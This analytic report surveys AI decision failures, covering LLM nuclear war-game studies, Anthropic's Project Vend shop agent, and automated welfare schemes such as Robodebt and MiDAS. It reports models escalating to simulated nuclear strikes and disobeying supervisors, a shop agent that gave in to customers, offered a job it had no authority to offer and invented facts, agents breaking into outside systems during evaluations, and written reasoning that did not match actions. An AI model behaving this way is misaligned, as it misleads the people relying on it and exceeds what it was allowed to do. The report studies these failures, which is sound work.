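*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which language models played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and again after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The game turned nuclear when the analysts then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

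This looks like the kind of specification error Wiener feared in war games, because the goal mentioned only the dispute. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

Software that follows written rules can fail in the same way. If a bank instructs a program to minimise defaults but leaves out its goal of making loans, the program can satisfy the instruction by rejecting every application. Someone could find this mistake by reading the instruction before the program handles any applications.

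### A pattern that fails on new cases

A language model learns most of the rules it follows from a huge number of examples, instead of having people write them. Training adjusts the model until it reproduces patterns in those examples, and some of the patterns hold only in the circumstances that produced the examples.

League and Dawson also ran a set of Napoleonic war games. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The real invasion took place that year, so the model was probably reproducing history instead of responding to the situation.

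A test on historical cases would miss this fault, because a model that repeats history will match the record. League and Dawson suggest starting with the exact record and gradually changing it to find out when a model stops following what really happened. This test matters more for a system that advises on crises than for most systems, because the next crisis will differ from the ones in its training texts.

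### Telling users what they want to hear

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, training makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users, whether or not they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Customers talked Claude into many discounts. One employee questioned offering staff a 25% discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

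The shop's owners wanted a profit and its customers wanted cheap goods, and Claudius tended to side with whoever was talking to it. The same tendency could make human review less reliable. If a loan officer tells a system that an applicant looks risky and asks whether it agrees, the system may repeat her opinion, and she may mistake that for independent support.

### Acting without authority

An agent that can send messages or operate other software may take an unauthorized step that seems to serve its goal. Its instructions may not say that the step is off limits, or the agent may give that limit too little weight.

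In a later phase of the shop experiment, an employee told Claudius that people were taking items without paying. According to Anthropic, Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. When another employee pointed this out, Claudius replied that its chief executive would have to approve the job anyway.

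Some simulations have produced much worse overreach. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. People had misconfigured the evaluations in Anthropic's cases, so the agents' behaviour was not the only cause.

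### Why reading the system is not enough

A program of written rules can also fail on new cases or do something its owners would not have allowed. If a bank's program refuses everyone without a credit history, it will turn away reliable applicants who have just arrived from abroad. But somebody wrote that rule, so the fault is again in what people told the program to do, and a colleague can find it by reading the code. The program will not learn habits from examples, and it will defer to a user's opinion only if someone wrote a rule for that.

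A trained model contains billions of numbers, and researchers can only partly work out what they do together. No single line among them is an instruction to send France into Russia. Sycophancy and overreach also depend on things outside the model, such as who is asking and which tools the model can use, so inspecting the model alone can't show when they will occur.

A reviewer can learn something from the reasoning a language model writes out, but can't count on it to predict the model's decision. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and made them assess the situation in writing before each move. In one game, Claude warned in its assessment that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation". In the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike, the kind that destroys a country and not just an army. Payne also found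 cases where the reasoning matched the behaviour. Claude, for instance, kept to its stated limit on escalation.

The alternative is to test the system, but asking it each question once isn't enough. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, asking each question five times with the options in shuffled order. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Some of the variation comes from the deliberate randomness in how language models choose their words, and some may come from the order of the options. An official who asked only once would not know whether the answer was the model's usual one.

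### Language models in simulated crises

The first widely cited experiment of this kind used models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight AI agents each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began after an invasion, after a cyberattack or with no earlier attack.

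All five models escalated early on, even in the scenario without an attack, and in some runs escalation jumped from one day to the next in ways the researchers could not predict. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

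Payne tested three newer models in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each game, two models played superpowers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an action, and then chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. They moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

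At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
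| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each column appears to count every move at or above that level, so a model that went straight to a strategic threat would count as having reached tactical use even if it had not fired anything.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

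### How much of the escalation came from the game

In Payne's simulation, whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne includes them in his totals for the models' behaviour. The objection is fair for the last column of the table, but accidents changed only about 7% of the two sides' roughly 650 moves, so they can't explain most of the escalation.

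The scoring may matter more, because the side that escalated further in each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that played to win had a reason to escalate that it would not have in a war where both sides could lose everything.

League and Dawson suspect that goals and rules like these cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the training texts. They argue that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much of the doubt that officials express in private never enters the training texts.

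If League and Dawson are right, the models are following a badly chosen goal, and people could fix the problem by changing the models' instructions. If Panda and Reddie are right, the models have learned a misleading pattern, which better instructions might not remove. Both explanations could be true, since a goal of winning may trigger the pattern.

Jensen and colleagues' results are consistent with a mix of causes. In otherwise identical scenarios, seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This suggests that the models draw on associations with the country's name, although it may make strategic sense to advise different countries differently. The researchers also got three models to choose nuclear options more often by telling them that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

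League and Dawson propose a fairly small experiment to test the two explanations. Researchers would run one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it has an assigned goal and whether it picks from a menu or describes its own moves. Their game differed from Payne's in both respects, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

### What the simulations cannot show

The rates in these studies are not directly comparable. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, which averaged about 31 moves counting both sides. The highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found in any model was 1.9%. If each move in a game had that chance of being a nuclear attack, and the moves were independent, about 45% of games would include at least one attack.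 Moves in a real crisis are not independent, but a low rate per answer can be dangerous if people consult the model every hour.

Running more games would make such rates more precise but would not show whether the choices were good. Nobody knows the right answer to most nuclear crises, and a threat that looks reckless might prevent a war. Rivera and colleagues told the agents that their actions would have real consequences, but the countries were named after colours, so a model had plenty of clues that the countries were imaginary. A model may behave differently when the names and the intelligence reports are real.

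Panda and Reddie also object that games between language models provide data about language models but little evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a good reason not to use the games to forecast human wars, but the games are still evidence about the models.

The simulations also leave out the person who would receive the advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told the news site Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he added that human strategists already get advice from chatbots. A cautious leader might ignore a model's recommendation to escalate, though the experiments on human review suggest that many people would not, especially if the argument was good and they had little time to decide.

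### A shop run by an AI agent

Project Vend had real customers and real money, but the stakes were low. For about a month in 2025, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office's messaging system. People from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the fridge.

Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It started taking pre-orders when an employee suggested it, and it refused orders for harmful substances. But the shop lost money. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which employees had requested as a joke and Claudius sold for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was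 free. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

The discounts were clearly sycophancy, but some of the other mistakes are harder to classify. The invented payment account is probably closest to a learned pattern that fails on new cases, since a model trained to write plausible text can produce plausible payment details when it has no real ones. Anthropic thought that many of the failures came from poor tools and instructions. If so, the people who set up the shop were partly to blame.

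On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

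In the next phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considered this among the most useful changes. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. But the improvement can't be credited to any one cause, because Anthropic changed several things at once and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

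Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite the chief executive.

The agents remained easy to mislead. Both were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

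### Whether people would do better

People also start wars, flatter their bosses and exceed their authority. Judging AI systems fairly requires knowing how often people do these things in the same position, and there is some evidence for crises. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues describe the same study more cautiously, saying that the models *can* be more aggressive and that their responses shift with the scenario. They add that the game had no nuclear options. Rivera and colleagues also note that people in similar war games tend to be more careful than the AI agents in their own study.

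This human baseline is also flawed because, as League and Dawson point out, war games push human players towards action. Outside games, no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which makes people look far more restrained than any model in Payne's study. But Payne warns that 80 years is a short record, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may have survived partly because no crisis has put it under enough pressure.

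There is little evidence for comparing AI systems with people on flattery and overreach. Anthropic judged Claudius against what it would expect from a human manager, not against a person running the same shop with the same mischievous customers. The laboratories' 2026 disclosures describe incidents, which don't show how many times an agent could have overstepped and didn't.

The comparison with people is more useful for finding remedies. Companies know that employees give in to customers and exceed their authority, so they write procedures, limit spending and require a second signature. Some of these measures worked on Claudius. The compulsory checks helped, and Anthropic never gave it a way to pay for purchases without asking a person. The second signature helped much less, because the chief executive ran on the same model and shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. It also missed the problem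 with the onion contract, and the deal stopped only because an employee happened to know the law.

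## Automated decisions in public agencies

A public agency applies the same rule to everyone it deals with, so one fault can do far more damage there than in an office shop. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people. One employee who knew the law was able to stop the onion contract, but Robodebt went ahead despite government lawyers' warnings that its method might conflict with the law, and it ran for more than four years. Michigan, the Netherlands and South Africa have had comparable failures.

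### How Robodebt found debts

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how officials used to check these earnings. The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer looked through the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

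Robodebt replaced most of this work with software that followed written rules:

1. The software took the total that an employer had reported for a person, often for a whole financial year.
2. If the total did not match what the person had declared, the department sent a letter telling them to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the total or could not explain the difference, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
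4. Wherever this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department demanded the money back, and could add a 10% penalty.

The fault is in the third step. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the next 13. She truthfully declares that she earned nothing while on benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

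| | Each of fortnights 1–13 | Each of fortnights 14–26 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| What a steady worker would have earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and that people can earn A$100 a fortnight before they lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. She would lose A$450 of her benefit on an income of A$1,000. The software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The penalty raises the debt to A$6,435, when the correct figure is zero. Averaging also understates her income in the first half of the year, but she drew no benefit then, so that error doesn't reduce the debt.

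The last row of the table shows why more careful arithmetic would not have helped. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit would have the same annual total as the woman, but a real debt. The two cases can't be distinguished from the annual figure, but they can be from payslips or an employer's breakdown, which compliance officers used to collect. Averaging would have been harmless in the woman's case if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to state the financial year.

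Many of the people robodebt examined had irregular earnings, partly because of government policy. Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

### Leaving the check to the accused

On the scale of delegation at the start of this report, Robodebt belongs with the systems whose decisions take effect unless someone stops them, and the person who had to stop each decision was the one said to owe the debt.

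People know when they worked, so there is a reasonable case for asking them about their earnings. But Robodebt asked about periods up to five years earlier, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The Royal Commission also found that staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people into replying online.

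Many people did not reply. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Others confirmed online that the annual total was right, as it often was, but were not warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

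Appeals were a weak substitute for the missing checks because Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated a debt, so a person who owed nothing might not know what to dispute.

Some people took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and a number of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. Nobody with the power to change the rule was willing to learn from these rulings. The department obtained other evidence for those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income, so each appeal could correct only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

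### Six warnings

The department did not lack information about the fault. The Royal Commission's account includes at least six occasions on which someone raised it.

| When | The warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal sent to Cabinet leaves out averaging and says that no new law is needed |
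| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and welfare groups report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks about its legality | Officials give him a false explanation, and he reports that the debts are accurate on the available information |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
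| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for one woman's debt | The department recalculates her debt, hoping to end her court case, and seeks more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, says that averages alone cannot prove a debt | The government ends the practice in November |

Wiener argued that people might notice and understand a machine's mistake too late to correct it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, however, officials understood the mistake before the scheme started, and newspapers were widely reporting its results by January 2017. The government took almost three more years to act. A better explanation of the software or a faster way to switch it off would have made little difference, because the people in charge did not want to stop using it.

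The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It later refunded the money. Some people's deaths were connected to the debts, and the latest settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

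### From blunder to misconduct

The courts' view of who was at fault changed as more documents appeared. Murphy (2021) approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* in June 2021. He thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

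The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which covered a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court has tried that claim. Beach expected the last payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

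The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

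The evidence of dishonesty was in emails, legal advice and drafts of a budget proposal. Someone who studied only the software in 2017 would have found a bad formula and could reasonably have called the affair a mistake. An investigation that examines only an automated system will miss this kind of dishonesty.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) blamed haste, ministers' demand for savings, officials' dishonesty and the failure of the bodies that should have stopped the scheme. Only two of its 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. In one, the Commission called for a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. In the other, it suggested a body to audit such systems. Publishing the algorithm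 might have worked well against Robodebt, since anyone who has had a casual job can see that dividing a year's pay by 26 may not show what a person earned in a given fortnight. It would help less with a trained model, which even experts can't understand just by reading it.

### The same shortcut in Michigan

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS's designers meant it to work without human oversight.

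One of MiDAS's rules averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been earning while claiming. Robodebt used the same shortcut to find debts, but MiDAS used it to find fraud, a more serious accusation because it implies that the person lied.

The claim that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong comes from the state's own review of some of the cases, though it is often attributed to an audit. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a lower rate from a later count, in which staff had reviewed 14,454 of another 28,000 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals, about 4,900 cases.

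Neither review covered every case, so neither figure is an error rate for the whole system. Some of the 4,900 may also have been real fraud, because the agency reversed these findings unless an employer could supply wages for each week, and many employers would not. Even so, the agency should never have made fraud findings that it couldn't support on review.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud rulings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. The US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging of claimants' earnings. Michigan settled a class action for US$20 million in 2022, about nine years after the first automatic rulings.

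### A model that learned whom to suspect

Unlike the other cases, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal partly involved a system that had learned from data. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay their entire childcare benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small paperwork errors.

A risk model trained on earlier cases helped officials choose whose claims to examine. It scored each application, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The score came without reasons, which encourages automation bias, because an official who opened a file knew that it had been rated high-risk but not why.

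The model caused only part of the harm. The requirement that parents repay everything after a small mistake came from a harsh reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years. Many families also came under suspicion without any score, through investigations of whole childcare agencies. A lawyer inside the tax authority warned in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts.

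The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, compared the scandal with Robodebt and complained that no Australian minister had been punished. The comparison is fair as far as how the two governments treated people on benefits. But removing the model would have left the Dutch rule on repayment in place, while removing the averaging from Robodebt would have prevented most of its false debts.

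### Appeals that repeat the mistake

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income. The grant now pays R370 a month, about US$23. New rules in April 2022 required people to apply online, and software checked their bank accounts and several government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the software could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received for somebody else. The databases were also out of date, so they could list an unemployed person as having a job.

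The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and has since risen to about 8 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new process, but its size doesn't show how many people were wrongly excluded. A check that works properly also removes ineligible people, and some applicants will have failed because the income limit was very low.

According to Roberts (2026), the applicants in the court case put the databases' error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals had failed. These are one side's figures. The 99% failure rate is much weaker evidence that the original decisions were correct than it would be in most systems, because people could not add new evidence when they appealed. Someone refused over a loan from a cousin, for example, could not use the appeal to show that the money was a loan, so the appeal would produce the same decision.

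The High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government on 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). It struck down rules including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. According to Fasken's *Breaking Barriers* (2025), the court also required the government to let people present new evidence on appeal.

The government appealed the ruling to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the social development department is waiting for the decision before it completes a wider policy on income support. The Institute for Economic Justice claims in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury has pushed the grants agency to use similar checks on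 grants for children, disabled people and older people. This is an allegation by one of the parties suing the government, but it shows how a disputed check can spread while a court is considering it.

The four cases compare as follows:

| | How the system worked | Who knew or objected | How long correction took | Main causes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Written rules | Government lawyers, from 2014 | Over four years to stop, with compensation due until 2028 | Officials, ministers and weak oversight |
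| MiDAS | Averaging followed a written rule | Federal officials, who disallowed averaging | About two years to stop, nine to settle | Averaged wages and the lack of human checks |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A risk model learned from data, but the repayment rule was written | A lawyer in the tax authority, in 2017 | Over three years from her warning to the inquiry's report | The tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts |
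| South Africa's grant | Written rules | Campaigners, who sued in 2023 | Nearly three years to a ruling, and the appeal is undecided | Old data, crude income checks and poor appeals |

### Why agencies automate

Despite these failures, comparing two databases is still a sensible way to find cases that need attention, and governments have a duty to recover money they paid in error. The failures do not show that agencies should go back to checking everything by hand. Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. At that rate, they would have needed more than 40 years to review the 866,857 possible overpayments that the scheme's planners had found in three financial years.

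Australia's Robodebt scheme mistakenly treated a mismatch between databases as proof of a debt. The Royal Commission also thought it likely that the 20,000 files officers reviewed each year had already yielded most of the money, because officers chose the files with the largest discrepancies. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt. Instead, it had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, refund about A$746 million, and agree to settlements totalling up to A$660 million.

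South Africa has a stronger case. Its grant was digital from the start and reached 16 million people during a pandemic, when many could not easily visit an office. A paper system would probably have been slower, and for someone without food a slow payment can be as bad as a wrong refusal. In court the government relied more on cost. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's warning that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That may be a good reason to limit the grant, but it doesn't justify using bad data to choose who gets it, because even a limited number of grants should go to people who qualify.

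Automation is easiest to defend when officials use it to choose which cases to examine and then establish the facts themselves. Britain is now trying this with a trained model.

### The Universal Credit trial

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim's payments are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is now testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review. The department says staff will always make the decision.

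The department says that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. That figure covers the whole programme, so it is evidence that reviews are useful but not that the model is.

The model's likely benefit is fewer pointless reviews. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At that rate, the department has to review 1,000 claims to find 210 errors, and 790 people go through an intrusive check for nothing. If a model doubled the rate to 42%, the department would find the same 210 errors in 500 reviews and spare 500 people the check. This would be good for claimants as well as taxpayers, provided the department did not use the saved time to review more people.

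A comparison is needed to tell whether the model does this. The department could review some claims chosen at random and others chosen by its existing method, then see which group contains the most errors. A random sample would also help with possible bias in the training data. If officials have examined disabled people's claims more closely in the past, they will have found more errors there, and a model trained on those results may rate disabled people as a higher risk. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

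The trial avoids one of Robodebt's mistakes, because a flag does not create a debt. It is closer to the Dutch risk model, where officials also checked the flagged cases. That check will be a weak safeguard if officials treat a flag as a sign of guilt, or if claimants have to prove that every past payment was right. The department could test for the first problem by mixing unlabelled, randomly chosen claims into the officials' work and checking whether they find fault with flagged claims less often when they don't know the model picked them.

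The department also says that some of the model's criteria must stay secret so that people cannot evade it. The concern about fraud is fair, but secrecy conflicts with the Australian recommendation that independent experts be able to examine an agency's algorithms. Letting an outside auditor see the criteria in confidence would largely address both concerns.

### WISeR and the contractor's share

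Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, began a programme called WISeR on 1 January 2026. Contractors in six states use AI to screen certain treatments, either before the patient receives them or before Medicare pays. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece that opposes the programme, objects that the contractors receive a share of the savings from their refusals.

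The government argues that some treatments are prone to waste and fraud, and that stopping a bad payment is better than trying to recover the money afterwards. An unnecessary operation can also hurt the patient. When the agency that runs Medicare announced the programme, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a treatment.

The payment scheme is a reason to doubt how well that check will work. Suppose a contractor earns 10% of whatever it saves. It would earn US$500 for refusing a US$5,000 treatment, whether or not the patient needed it, and nothing for approving it. Unless the contract takes the money back for wrong refusals and penalises them, the contractor and the clinicians it employs have little reason to look for them. A more accurate model would not change this incentive, and might make it worse if the contractor used the model to find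 patients who were unlikely to appeal.

The Contrarian's article treats WISeR as a continuation of earlier failures such as MiDAS. It may prove to be one, but the article offers no results from the programme, and a rule about averaging wages is weak evidence of how well a model judges medical need. It would be more useful to have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that patients never appealed. The success rate of appeals would not be enough, because the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal.

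### How much of the harm needed AI

Most of the harm in these cases did not require advanced AI. Robodebt divided one number by another, MiDAS averaged wages, and South Africa's system looked for deposits and matched names in databases. A clerk could have made the same mistakes by hand. The Dutch model involved machine learning, but the demand that ruined families came from a legal rule written by people.

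Automation mattered because it made the mistakes easy to repeat. Australia's compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but in September 2016 Robodebt began sending about that many notices a week. If officers had still needed to contact employers, income averaging could not have spread so far so quickly, and some officers would probably have refused to raise debts they could see were false.

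More capable AI might even have prevented some of the errors. The department relied on averages because collecting better evidence took up staff time. Software that could read payslips or request weekly wages from employers would reduce that work. But it would help only if the agency wanted accurate results, and by 2017 Robodebt's managers had good reason to know that the scheme's results were inaccurate.

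These cases offer little reassurance about newer systems. Most of the decisions date from before agencies had language models, and the faults that reach a court may not be typical. A lawyer can explain to a judge in a few minutes why dividing a year's income by 26 gives the wrong answer, but to show that a trained model is unfair, she may need thousands of its decisions and a reliable record of what each should have been, and a person who has just lost a benefit will have neither.

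## Errors that many decision-makers share

Robodebt's averaging rule reached so many people because one department applied it to everyone. Separate organisations can spread a mistake just as widely if they all use the same AI system, or different systems that fail on the same cases. Their errors are then correlated, meaning that they make the same mistake at the same time. A system that makes mistakes less often than people can therefore still raise the risk of a very large failure.

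### A lower average and a worse extreme

Suppose 1,000 offices each decide one case, and the staff of each office have a 10% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the other offices. About 100 decisions will be wrong, usually within 20 of that number and almost never more than 200. Now suppose every office hands its decision to the same system, which gets all 1,000 cases right 95% of the time and all of them wrong the other 5%.

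| | Average number wrong | Chance that more than 200 are wrong | Average left uncorrected if an appeals body can fix 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent staff | 100 | Practically none | Practically none |
| One shared system | 50 | 5% | 40 |

If each wrong decision does the same harm, independently of the others, the offices should adopt the system, because it halves the harm. They should hesitate if only a limited number of errors can be corrected, as the last column shows. An appeals body that can fix 200 decisions would repair almost everything the staff got wrong, but one time in 20 the shared system would leave 800 errors it couldn't fix. Similarly, an economy can absorb the failure of a few lenders much more easily than the failure of most of them.

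Shared errors also remove second chances. If three banks each independently refuse 10% of good applicants, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they share a system that refuses 5% of good applicants, all three will refuse one in 20.

A mistake shared by a thousand offices, though, is hard to overlook, and one correction can fix it everywhere, whereas offices with their own bad habits must each be corrected separately. This is an advantage only if the results are visible early and the people in charge want to fix the mistake, and those in charge of Robodebt did not.

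### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without the kind of unexpected shock that the analogy suggests.

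In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

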